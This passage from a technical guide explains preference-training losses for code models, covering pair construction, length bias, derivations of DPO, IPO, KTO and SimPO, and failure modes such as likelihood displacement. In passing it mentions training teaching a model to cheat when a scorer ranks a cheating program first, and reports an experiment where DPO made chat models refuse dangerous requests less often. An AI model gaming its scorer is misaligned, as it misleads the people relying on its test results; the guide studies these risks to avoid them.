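Suppose the model forgets the sort in 20% of its attempts, as in program F. Halving that rate through training frees 10 percentage points of probability, much of which can go to correct programs. But if a mutated program contains a mistake the model would make once in a billion attempts, making that mistake a thousand times rarer has no visible effect on what the model writes.

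But the ranking loss rewards both changes, because it depends on ratios of probabilities. Training will adjust the model's parameters to make the billion-to-one mistake even rarer, and those adjustments also affect other programs. A mutated program shares nearly all its lines with a correct program that the model often writes, so lowering its probability may also make the model less likely to write the correct lines. This would explain why mutated failures did harm, while other models' failures only helped less.

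Programs with artificial bugs can also be recognizable by something other than the bug. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a public dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected version of each program has inserted bugs and the accepted version has explanations within the code. A model trained on these pairs could do well by preferring code with explanations, whether or not it works.

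### Pairs that locate the error

B and E should make an excellent training pair, since they differ only in the bug. But an ordinary ranking loss rejects E as a whole, including its correct lines. Wu and colleagues found this problem with pairs of nearly identical programs and developed Target-DPO, which penalizes only the lines that changed.

Their pairs come from debugging. GPT-4o writes a task, a program and tests. If the program fails, GPT-4o is given the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times. The version that finally passes becomes the chosen program, and a randomly selected earlier version becomes the rejected one. A line-by-line comparison finds the lines of the rejected version that the repair removed or altered. The loss includes the whole chosen program but only those lines of the rejected one. For B over E, it would include only the line of E that sets the end of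 the loop.

Wu and colleagues also discarded pairs in which only comments, formatting or variable names had changed, and pairs whose rejected version had more than 20 changed lines. These and other filters reduced 104,000 examples to 59,000.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score fell from 43.9 to 41.1 after training on these pairs with plain DPO, but rose to 55.3 with Target-DPO. CodeQwen1.5-Chat fell from 49.3 to 47.0 with DPO and rose to 52.5 with Target-DPO. So a developer who pairs very similar programs and trains on them with the standard DPO loss may well make the model worse.

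However, much of Target-DPO's gain probably comes from imitation. In plain DPO, the lines that two programs share largely cancel out. Target-DPO removes these lines from the rejected side only, so the loss raises the probability of the entire chosen program, much as imitation training would. On a different average, ordinary imitation of the chosen programs raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 52.1 to 63.2, and Target-DPO with an extra imitation term raised it to 65.3. Imitation raised CodeQwen1.5-Chat from 58.4 to 60.2, less than half of the gain from Target-DPO, which raised it to 62.5. GPT-4o wrote the programs, so both models were also learning from a stronger model.

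The details of the masking strongly affected the results. When only the changed lines counted in both programs, the models began to lose their ability to write complete programs. Adding one or two lines of context around each change in the rejected program lowered CodeQwen1.5-Chat's average from 69.6 to 64.1, below its score of 65.6 before this training. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that the method could be fragile.

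Debugging is not essential. With 10,000 pairs of each kind, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 52.1 to 64.1 on pairs from debugging and to 62.3 on pairs from ordinary sampling. A developer without a stronger model could have the model repair its own failures, as *ProSec* does for security flaws. Matching each failing candidate with the passing one that shares the most lines with it, such as E with B, would take even less compute.

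For agents that operate web pages, *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly recommends pairing a passing action with a failing one on the same page, rather than pairing two complete runs.

#### Testing each function separately

STEP-KTODER (Nechnech et al., August 2026) finds faults by running tests instead of comparing texts. The model in training receives an expert solution split into empty functions and fills them in. The researchers then test the model's functions one at a time, substituting each for the expert's version in the expert's program, so that a bug in one function doesn't make another look faulty.

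Each candidate program gets a good or bad label, as does each of its functions that has valid tests. Of the testable functions, 83% had valid tests. Training adds a KTO loss on the functions to a KTO loss on whole programs. If a failing program has one faulty function and three correct ones, the program-level loss lowers the probability of all four, while the function-level loss raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers that of the faulty one.

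The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on LiveCodeBench and on BigCodeBench Hard, a set of 148 realistic tasks that use many software libraries.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench Hard | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| DPO | 11.5 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
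| Target-DPO | 10.8 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| KTO on whole programs | 11.5 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| STEP-KTODER | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

Nechnech and colleagues report that the Qwen model improved on KTO by 11.3% on BigCodeBench Hard, which amounts to solving 19 tasks instead of 17. The DeepSeek model gained one task. The Qwen model beat KTO on both benchmarks in all three repeated runs, so its gain is probably real, though small. On HumanEval and MBPP, the two methods were nearly equal.

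The Target-DPO results in this table are a weak test of the method. Nechnech and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' 59,000 pairs but trained only a small set of added parameters, with a learning rate one-twentieth of the original.

Most of STEP-KTODER's advantage came from programs whose labels disagreed, such as a program that passed all its tests although one of its functions failed. One candidate for a scheduling task passed the dataset's tests even though one function could return too small a number. Training on the whole program's label alone would have rewarded that bug. When the researchers ignored such disagreements, the Qwen model's score on BigCodeBench Hard fell to 11.5%, the same as with KTO. With the function labels alone, it scored 10.0%.

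They also tried replacing the function tests with a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, which read each function and its tests and predicted whether it would pass. The judge recognised 94.1% of the failing functions, but it also marked 47.8% of the working ones as failing, so its predictions for working functions were close to chance. Training on its labels lowered the Qwen model's score on BigCodeBench Hard from 12.8% to 9.5%, below the untrained model's score. This drop would have been hard to predict from the judge's overall agreement with the tests, which was 73.2%.

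Besides the outline, the expert solutions supply the expected output of each function test and the program in which each function runs. The solutions can't always be split into functions. After the rewrite, 89% of those from APPS still passed their original tests, but only 44% of those from TACO did, and the tasks that remained were mostly easier ones. A developer without expert solutions could try using one of the model's passing programs instead, but any bug the tests had missed would then carry over into the expected outputs.

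### When length becomes the lesson

If the developer in the example always breaks ties by speed, A is the chosen program in every pair. A is also the shorter program in four of the five pairs, those with D, E, F and H. If the same happens across thousands of tasks, the model can lower the loss just by writing shorter programs.

Length can affect the loss even when the model learns nothing about the task, because a program's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. In the pair C over G, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 0.80 to C and 0.15 to G, so the gap widens by 0.65. In the pair A over D, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 widens the gap by 0.35, because A is shorter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the same tendency in DPO, whose updates favour long answers if the chosen ones are systematically longer.

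In ordinary text, people often prefer longer answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on human comparisons lengthened a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 96 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 68.

With code, whether correct programs are longer or shorter than incorrect ones depends on where the programs come from. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, analysed 65,663 programs by 73 models and found that passing programs were longer on average. But stronger models tend to write longer programs, which can produce this pattern even if no single model's longer programs pass more often. On hard tasks, eight of the ten models in their detailed tables wrote fewer lines in their passing programs than in their programs overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged 39 lines when it passed and 46 overall. Some of this difference may arise because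 models solve the easier of these tasks. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) also found that incorrect programs were longer than correct ones at every level of difficulty.

Pairs from many models may therefore teach a model to write long programs, while pairs from a single model are more likely to teach it to write short ones. The shorter programs in *Code-Optimise* are consistent with this. A model could also learn to leave out comments, since incorrect programs usually contain more of them, according to *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024).

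#### Balancing the pairs

The simplest remedy is to drop pairs whose programs differ too much in length. The LLM-jp-4 developers excluded a pair if one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. Without H, the example has 12 pairs of a passing and a failing program, and this rule keeps five: B over D, E and F, and C over D and E. It removes every pair containing A, the fastest program. The rule limits how much the lengths differ, but the chosen program is still longer in three of the five remaining pairs and shorter in only one.

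*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) instead samples evenly from pairs whose chosen answer is longer and pairs whose chosen answer is shorter. Length alone then predicts the chosen answer no better than chance. This works best if the length differences are also similar in size across the two groups, because 1,000 pairs whose chosen program is 60 tokens shorter would outweigh 1,000 pairs whose chosen program is 5 tokens longer.

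Developers can also balance the pairs within each task. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes an earlier scheme for reasoning models that pairs the shortest correct answer with both the longest and the shortest incorrect ones. In the example, this scheme keeps A in the data and prefers it to both D and G, one of which is longer than A and the other shorter.

Another option is to correct for length in the loss, for example by dividing by the number of tokens, but this can overcorrect. In the *BA-DPO* experiments, one earlier method removed 77% to 89% of the added length but left the models biased toward shorter answers, even where people had preferred the longer one.

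Comparing program lengths before and after training is worthwhile whatever the remedy, because a shorter program gives a static analyser less code to flag. *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning* (2025) includes this check. On CodeContests, the average length of correct programs fell from 154 to 136 tokens, which might have explained the better quality score. But the score also improved on MBPP and LiveCodeBench, where the programs did not become shorter.

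### How many pairs to take from each task

If k of n candidates pass, there are k × (n − k) possible pairs of a passing and a failing program. With 20 candidates, a task that the model solves once yields 19 pairs, and a task that it solves ten times yields 100. Training on all of these pairs would give the second task about five times as much weight as the first. The 19 pairs from the harder task also share the same passing program, which the model may memorise.

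Easy tasks dominate in a different way when the loss uses individual programs, as KTO's does. A task where 18 of 20 programs pass supplies 18 times as many good examples as a task where only one passes. Nechnech and colleagues avoid this by keeping at most one passing and one failing program per task. Among the failing programs, they prefer one with both correct and faulty functions, because it shows most clearly where the error is.

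More pairs from the same tasks don't necessarily add information. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares ways of building pairs for a model that writes sonnets. DPO raised a score for similarity to the original poems by 0.28 points with 65 pairs from 65 prompts, but brought no gain with 325 pairs from 65 prompts. The experiment was tiny and didn't involve code, but it gives no reason to build more pairs per prompt.

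A cap of one to three pairs per task is a sensible starting point. *Code-Optimise* draws a new pair for each pass through the data, which uses more of the candidate programs without giving any task extra weight. A developer who wants to use every pair at once can divide each pair's weight by the number of pairs from its task.

Some tasks are better discarded. KTO can learn from a task on which every candidate fails, but Zhang and colleagues dropped such tasks even when they used KTO. A task is also a poor source of pairs if its only failures are programs that don't run, or if its passing and failing programs differ only in comments or layout. Differences in comments or layout rarely affect what a program does, so the scoring is probably wrong.

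Limiting the number of attempts at each hard task saves money. In Wu and colleagues' debugging procedure, 36.7% of GPT-4o's programs passed at the first attempt and 67.5% passed after five repairs, but the fifth repair added only 1.2 percentage points. The researchers then drew 15 new samples for each of 5,000 tasks that still had no passing program, and solved only 4% of these tasks.

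## The ranking losses, step by step

A loss measures how badly the model does on a training example, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The simplest ranking loss drops to zero once the model scores the chosen program above the rejected one. The most widely used one, DPO, never reaches zero, which causes more trouble when tests rank the programs than when people do.

### Hinge losses

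RRHF, by Yuan and colleagues, compares answers by their average log-probability per token, p. The ranking loss for a pair is

max(0, p(rejected) − p(chosen)).

If the chosen program's log-probability averages −0.40 per token and the rejected one's averages −0.35, the loss is 0.05. Training raises the first average and lowers the second until they meet. The loss is then zero, and the pair has no further effect. This is called a hinge loss because its graph is flat on one side of that point and sloped on the other, like an open hinge.

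With more than two answers, Yuan and colleagues sum this loss over every pair with different ranks, then add an imitation term for the best answer, with the same weight as the ranking term. When they trained Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, its average score from a reward model rose from −1.18 to −1.03. Without the ranking term it rose only to −1.14, so most of the gain came from ranking.

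This loss treats even a tiny lead as a success. If the two averages are −0.349 and −0.350, the loss is zero, although the model hardly prefers either program. A margin δ (delta) requires a clear lead. The ranking term in SLiC-HF, by Zhao and colleagues, uses whole log-probabilities instead of averages:

max(0, δ − log P(chosen) + log P(rejected)).

Zhao and colleagues set the margin δ to 1. If the chosen program has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one has −38, the loss is 1 + 40 − 38 = 3. The loss reaches zero when the chosen program's log-probability is 1 higher than the rejected one's, which makes the chosen program about 2.7 times as probable. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out because their results were good without it and tuning it would have taken time.

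SLiC-HF also has an imitation term, and Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of target for it. With the dataset's summaries as targets, a ranking model rated the trained model's summaries above the dataset's 86.2% of the time. With the model's own best-ranked samples as targets, the figure was 85.5%. If this carries over to code, a passing candidate can serve as the target instead of an expert solution.

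Neither ranking term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Only the imitation term limits that movement, and it does so indirectly. DPO, by contrast, includes the starting model in its ranking loss.

### Deriving DPO from a reward

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the goal of earning a high reward while staying close to the frozen copy. Below, P(y) is the probability the model in training gives to program y, and P₀(y) is the probability the frozen copy gives to it. Both depend on the task, which the formulas leave out.

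If every program has a reward r(y), the goal is to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log(P(y) / P₀(y)),

where both averages run over programs that the model writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The setting β (beta) is the price of moving away from the frozen copy.

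The next step is to find the best possible model for this goal. Dividing the expression by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log(P(y) / P₀(y)) − r(y)/β = log(P(y) / (P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β))).

The products P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to one over all programs, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

P*(y) = P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

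The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between P and P*, minus log Z. Z doesn't depend on P, and the divergence is smallest when P equals P*, so P* is the best model. P* is the frozen copy with each program's probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a passing program earns a reward of 1, a failing one earns 0, and the frozen copy passes 20% of the time. With β = 1, passing programs become 2.7 times as likely relative to failing ones, and the best model passes 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the best model passes 99.98% of the time. The probabilities of passing programs relative to each other don't change. A program that the frozen copy would never write still has a probability of zero.

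Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(y) = β log(P*(y) / P₀(y)) + β log Z.

So anyone who has the best model and the frozen copy can work out every part of the reward except Z. Z is a sum over every text the model could write, and that is far too many terms to add up.

Comparing two programs removes this obstacle. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each competitor a strength and predicts how often one beats another. With rewards as strengths, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

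σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference in strength matters. Both programs answer the same task, so they have the same Z, and it cancels.

Let Δ(y) = log P(y) − log P₀(y) be the change in a program's log-probability since training began. Putting the model in training in place of P*, the predicted probability that the chosen program wins is σ(β(Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected))). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

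DPO loss = −log σ(β(Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected))).

In DPO, the margin is the quantity in the outer brackets, including β. It is the lead that the model has, whereas the margin in a hinge loss is the lead that the model has to reach. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that if the frozen copy gives every program some probability, every reward function corresponds to some model under this substitution, up to a constant for each task that doesn't affect comparisons.

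### A worked pair and its gradient

Suppose the frozen copy gives the chosen program a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The model being trained starts out identical to the frozen copy, so neither log-probability has changed yet, the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, whatever its log-probabilities, so a different average loss at the first step usually means there is a bug.

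| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | −40 | −38 | −2 |
| After training | −39 | −41 | 2 |
| Change (Δ) | +1 | −3 | 4 |

With β = 0.1, the margin after training is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is 0.599, the loss is 0.513. The model is now about seven times as likely to write the chosen program as the rejected one, whereas before training it favored the rejected program by the same ratio. Log-probabilities of −45 for the chosen program and −47 for the rejected one would give the same loss, even though both are lower than at the start.

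The gradient shows how the parameters affect the loss, and training moves them in the opposite direction. For DPO, the gradient is

−β × σ(−margin) × (gradient of log P(chosen) − gradient of log P(rejected)).

Each step tends to raise the probability of the chosen program and lower that of the rejected one, with equal force. The factor σ(−margin) sets the pair's weight, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. The weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.40 once the margin reaches 0.4. It is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model has the pair badly wrong.

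Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight. It raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, and it pushes a rejected answer down just as hard when that answer is already very improbable. When asked to summarise a Reddit post, the resulting model wrote "girl" followed by a long string of "when".

### When a test replaces a human judge

The Bradley–Terry model describes judges who sometimes disagree. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) states that the model assumes a preference depends only on the strengths of the two items compared, and that preferences are transitive, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Test results meet both conditions more easily than human judgments do, because the number of tests a program passes is a single score.

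Tests cause a problem for this loss because they are too consistent. If 73% of people prefer one summary to another, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. But a program that passes always beats one that fails, and σ reaches 100% only at an infinite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss.

In their comparison of DPO and PPO, Xu and colleagues give a small example with three possible answers. The frozen copy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The data contain one pair, with the first answer chosen over the second. If the trained model gives them probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

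log(1 + (b/a)^β),

which is lowest when b = 0, for any a above zero. A model that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the lowest possible loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. The original goal would rule this model out, because the KL penalty for writing something the frozen copy never writes is infinite.

With tests, the reward is also known, so the derivation implies how far apart the two programs should be. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the formula for the reward gives

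Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected) = (1 − 0)/β,

or 10 when β = 0.1. That is a margin of 1 and a DPO loss of 0.313. Training continues past this point because the pairs record only which program won.

Errors in the tests don't reliably limit the margin either. The unit tests in the earlier worked example ordered 21 pairs correctly for every one they reversed. If the model couldn't tell the two kinds apart, its best margin would be log 21, or about 3, which is a difference of 30 in log-probability at β = 0.1. But a large model can memorise individual pairs, including the reversed ones. In practice, developers limit the margin by stopping training early. *Code-Optimise* and *CodeDPO* kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out data.

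#### A finite target: IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), a loss with a finite target, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they were responding partly to DPO's lack of a separate reward model. A reward model usually has a moderating effect, and without one DPO can push the model being trained towards always giving the same answer.

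IPO replaces the reward with the probability that the model's answer beats one from a fixed model, and keeps the KL penalty, with τ (tau) in place of β. A probability can't exceed 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts this with the reward implied by DPO, which has no upper limit and can therefore outweigh the penalty. The loss for a pair is

IPO loss = (Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected) − 1/(2τ))².

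The ½ in the target follows from pass-or-fail tests. Suppose a share q of the fixed model's programs pass, and a tie counts as half a win. A passing program beats all the failing ones and ties with the rest, so it wins 1 − q/2 of its comparisons. A failing program loses to all the passing ones and ties with the rest, so it wins (1 − q)/2. The difference is ½ for any q, and dividing it by τ gives the target.

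With τ = 0.1, the target difference is 5. In the worked pair, the IPO loss starts at 25, falls to 1 when the difference reaches 4, and is zero at 5. At 6 the loss is back to 1, so training would reduce the difference. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the same pair apart as training proceeds, relative to its push at the start.

| Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected) | Hinge with a margin of 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
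|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 54% | −100% |
| 50 | 0% | 1% | −900% |

IPO is worth considering when training runs for many passes over pairs with near-certain labels. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a pair that starts far enough in the wrong order stays in that order, because the target is relative to the frozen copy. If the frozen copy gives the chosen program a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30, the loss reaches zero while the rejected program is still ahead by 5, which makes it about 150 times as probable. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls the gap between the two programs but not how far each one moves.

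### Good and bad labels without pairs: KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based their loss on prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with some reference point, and that they are more sensitive to losses. In KTO, the outcome is the change in a program's log-probability, Δ. The reference point, z, is the KL divergence between the model and the frozen copy, which is the average change over programs that the model now writes. Nechnech and colleagues use the loss in this form:

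- for a good program, λ_D × (1 − σ(β(Δ − z)));
- for a bad program, λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − Δ))).

The two weights, λ_D for good ("desirable") programs and λ_U for bad ("undesirable") ones, are settings. With both at 1, every program starts with a loss of 0.5. Suppose that after some training the reference point z is 0.5, and β is 0.1. In the worked pair, the chosen program has a change of +1, so its loss is 0.488, and the rejected one has a change of −3, so its loss is 0.413. A good program has to gain more than the reference point to bring its loss below 0.5, so raising every program by the same amount doesn't help.

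Because KTO doesn't need pairs, a developer can use all 20 candidates for a task even if only one passes. The weights λ_D and λ_U keep the more common label from dominating the loss. With 1,000 passing programs and 9,000 failing ones, for example, setting λ_D to 9 and λ_U to 1 gives the two groups equal total weight.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained chat models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and found that KTO matched or beat DPO. They split each pair into one good and one bad example, so both methods learned from the same answers. KTO still matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the good examples. They argue that the choice of loss should depend on the setting, and don't claim that KTO is the best in general.

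The main reason to use KTO for code is an uneven mix of passing and failing programs. A developer can still form one DPO pair from any task that has both, but doing so leaves many of the programs unused. *CodeDPO* slightly overstates the problem when it says that the imbalance in the *PLUM* data made KTO the only option.

KTO suffered badly from mislabelled pairs in the *DSTC* experiments described earlier, although it might be expected to tolerate wrong labels better than DPO. Its push on a program is strongest when Δ equals z and weakens as Δ moves away from z in either direction, so a program labelled good that has become much less probable has little influence. DPO gives such a pair more weight. One possible reason for KTO's poor result is that the push weakens slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, Δ has to be about 18 away from z before the push drops to half its maximum.

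### Losses over a whole ranking

A scorer that measures runtime can rank all the passing candidates. RRHF uses the full ranking by adding up a pairwise loss over every pair. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists, instead treats the ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best program from the whole list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, a program's chance of being picked is proportional to e^s, where s is its strength.

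Rafailov and colleagues give a version of DPO for this model, with s = βΔ as the strength. For programs ranked 1 to K, the loss is

−log of the product, over k = 1 to K, of e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + e^(s_(k+1)) + … + e^(s_K)).

The unknown Z cancels again, and with two programs the formula reduces to ordinary DPO. Suppose the ranking, from best to worst, is a fast correct program, a slow correct one and a broken one. At the start all strengths are zero, so the model gives this order a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the loss is 1.79. If training brings the strengths to 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, the probability rises to 0.447 × 0.599 = 0.268 and the loss falls to 1.32.

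*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) introduces PRO, which uses the same kind of product but measures each answer's strength by its average log-probability per token, so it doesn't need a frozen copy. It also adds an imitation term for the top answer. The argument for PRO is that comparing only the best answer with each of the others wastes information about how the others rank.

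Whole-ranking losses need a strict order, which tests alone rarely provide, and ordering tied programs arbitrarily would teach the model false preferences. They also take more memory than pairwise losses, because the model has to process all the programs for a task together. They therefore suit short lists ranked by a precise scorer, and pairs are simpler in most other cases.

### Averages without a frozen copy: SimPO

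Simple preference optimization (SimPO), which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024, combines the per-token average of RRHF, the required lead of SLiC-HF and the smooth curve of DPO:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β(p(chosen) − p(rejected)) − γ).

p is again the average log-probability per token, and γ (gamma) sets the required lead. The data are ordinary pairs. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the pair with averages of −0.40 and −0.35 has a loss of 1.39. The loss falls to 0.693 when the chosen program leads by 0.5 per token, and keeps falling slowly as the lead grows.

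SimPO uses averages, so it is worth considering when the two programs in a pair differ a lot in length. It also doesn't need the frozen copy, but that saves less memory than it may seem. The frozen copy never changes, so a developer using DPO can compute its log-probabilities once for all the programs and then unload it.

Per-token averages work less well for near-identical programs. Programs B and E in the previous section have 55 tokens each and differ only in the number that ends the loop. A lead of 0.5 per token adds up to 27.5 over the whole program, and nearly all of it would have to come from that one number. If the model already gives the right number a high probability, it would have to lower the wrong number's probability to about one in a trillion. A much smaller γ makes more sense for pairs like this.

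### Settings: β, the learning rate and the imitation term

In DPO, a smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy. To reach a margin of 3, where a pair's weight is nearly zero, the two log-probabilities have to move apart by 6 when β is 0.5 and by 30 when it is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. Neither *Code-Optimise* nor *CodeDPO* states the β behind its results, which makes those results harder to reproduce.

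The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. It has to be small for DPO, because moving them further keeps lowering the loss.

| Work | Loss | Learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gee and colleagues, code | DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | up to 30 |
| Nechnech and colleagues, code | DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Nechnech and colleagues, code | KTO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues (*CodeDPO*), code | DPO with an imitation term | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | up to 10 |
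| Rafailov and colleagues, text | DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, text | Hinge with an imitation term | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, text | Hinge with an imitation term | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 |

The learning rates for DPO on code differ by a factor of ten, and the amount of training differs even more. *Code-Optimise* used one new pair per task in each pass, so each model saw at most 5,500 to 7,800 pairs. *CodeDPO* made ten passes over 114,000 pairs, which comes to 1.14 million counting repeats. Any difference between their results may therefore come partly from the amount of training. A developer might start with a learning rate near 5 × 10⁻⁷ and increase it only if the loss on held-back pairs barely changes. *Code-Optimise* also raises the rate gradually over the first 10% of training, and DPO's original recipe does so over the first 150 steps.

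An imitation term adds α × (−log P(chosen)) to the ranking loss, where α (alpha) is its weight. It trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen program itself, not just its probability relative to the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues added it in *CodeDPO* to make training more stable, but they don't state the weight.

The effect of an imitation term's weight depends on whether the software sums or averages the term over tokens. In the worked pair after training, DPO pushes up the chosen program's log-probability with a force of 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.04. A summed imitation term with a weight of 1 pushes with a force of 1, which is 25 times as strong, so the training is mostly imitation. If the software averages the term over 100 tokens, the force is 0.01, a quarter of DPO's. Before copying a weight from a paper, a developer has to check whether it applies to a sum or an average. Yuan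 and colleagues tried giving the ranking term more weight instead, multiplying it by 10 and by 100, but early results were worse than with equal weights.

### Matching the loss to the scorer

Numeric scores carry more information than a ranking. One simple way to keep some of that information is to make the margin in a hinge loss grow with the difference in score, an option that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes for SLiC-HF. A program that passes seven tests would then need a larger margin over one that passes three than over one that passes six.

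The second is to use the scores as strengths in the Bradley–Terry model. Scores of 7 and 6 give the better program a 73% chance of winning, and the developer trains towards that percentage instead of 100%:

loss = −0.73 × log σ(margin) − 0.27 × log σ(−margin).

For this pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. Like IPO, it has a finite target, but the target differs from pair to pair. Doubling all the scores doubles the target, so the developer has to decide how much one more passed test is worth.

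| What the scorer produces | Loss to try first | Alternatives | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with both results on most tasks | DPO, stopped early | IPO for long training; SimPO if lengths differ a lot | DPO has no finite best margin for certain labels |
| Pass or fail, with very unbalanced labels | KTO, with weights that balance the two labels | DPO on one pair per mixed task | Wrong labels can do a lot of harm |
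| An ordered list without ties | DPO on pairs with a clear difference | Plackett–Luce form of DPO; PRO; a hinge loss over all pairs | Arbitrary order among equally good programs |
| A numeric score, such as tests passed or runtime | Hinge loss with a margin that grows with the score difference | DPO with percentages from the Bradley–Terry model | The scale of the scores sets the target |

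## How training goes wrong and how it shows

A ranking loss can fall while the model gets worse at writing programs, even though a falling loss is usually the first sign that training works. Training may make good programs less probable along with bad ones. It may also teach the model to cheat if the scorer ranked a cheating program first.

### When the chosen program becomes less likely

The worked pair in the previous section started with log-probabilities of −40 for the chosen program and −38 for the rejected one. If training ends at −42 and −50, the first has fallen by 2 and the second by 12, a difference of 10. With β = 0.1 the margin is 1, and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313, but the chosen program is about 7.4 times less probable than before training. Final values of −38 and −46 would give the same loss, with the chosen program about 7.4 times more probable than before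 training.

The loss can improve while the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It also happens outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both the chosen and the rejected answers in held-out pairs were much less probable after DPO than before.

#### Where the probability goes

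Any probability that the two programs in a pair lose goes to programs that nobody compared. In the earlier three-answer example, the DPO loss is at its minimum even though the model gives 90% of its probability to an answer that the frozen copy never writes. Real language models never give a program a probability of exactly zero, so Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO, whose KL penalty applies to everything the model writes, kept such responses improbable.

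The shift does no harm if the probability moves to equally good programs. In the duplicate exercise, the model might write the sorting program less often and instead compare the length of the list with the number of distinct values. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign, and they call a case catastrophic when much worse answers become more likely. They found both kinds with a single prompt and one-word answers. In the benign case, they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest while lower-case "yes" became more likely. In the catastrophic case, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while "Yes" became more likely.

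Another experiment was meant to make two chat models refuse dangerous requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the share of training requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training the models against the lower-ranked refusal in a pair had evidently made refusals in general less likely.

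The closest parallel in code is a speed pair, in which both programs are correct. Displacement in speed pairs could make correct programs less likely in general. This isn't inevitable, since training on pairs that favored the faster program raised CodeLlama-13B's pass rate in *Code-Optimise*, but a developer who trains on speed pairs should watch the pass rate as closely as the runtime.

#### Why near-identical programs are exposed

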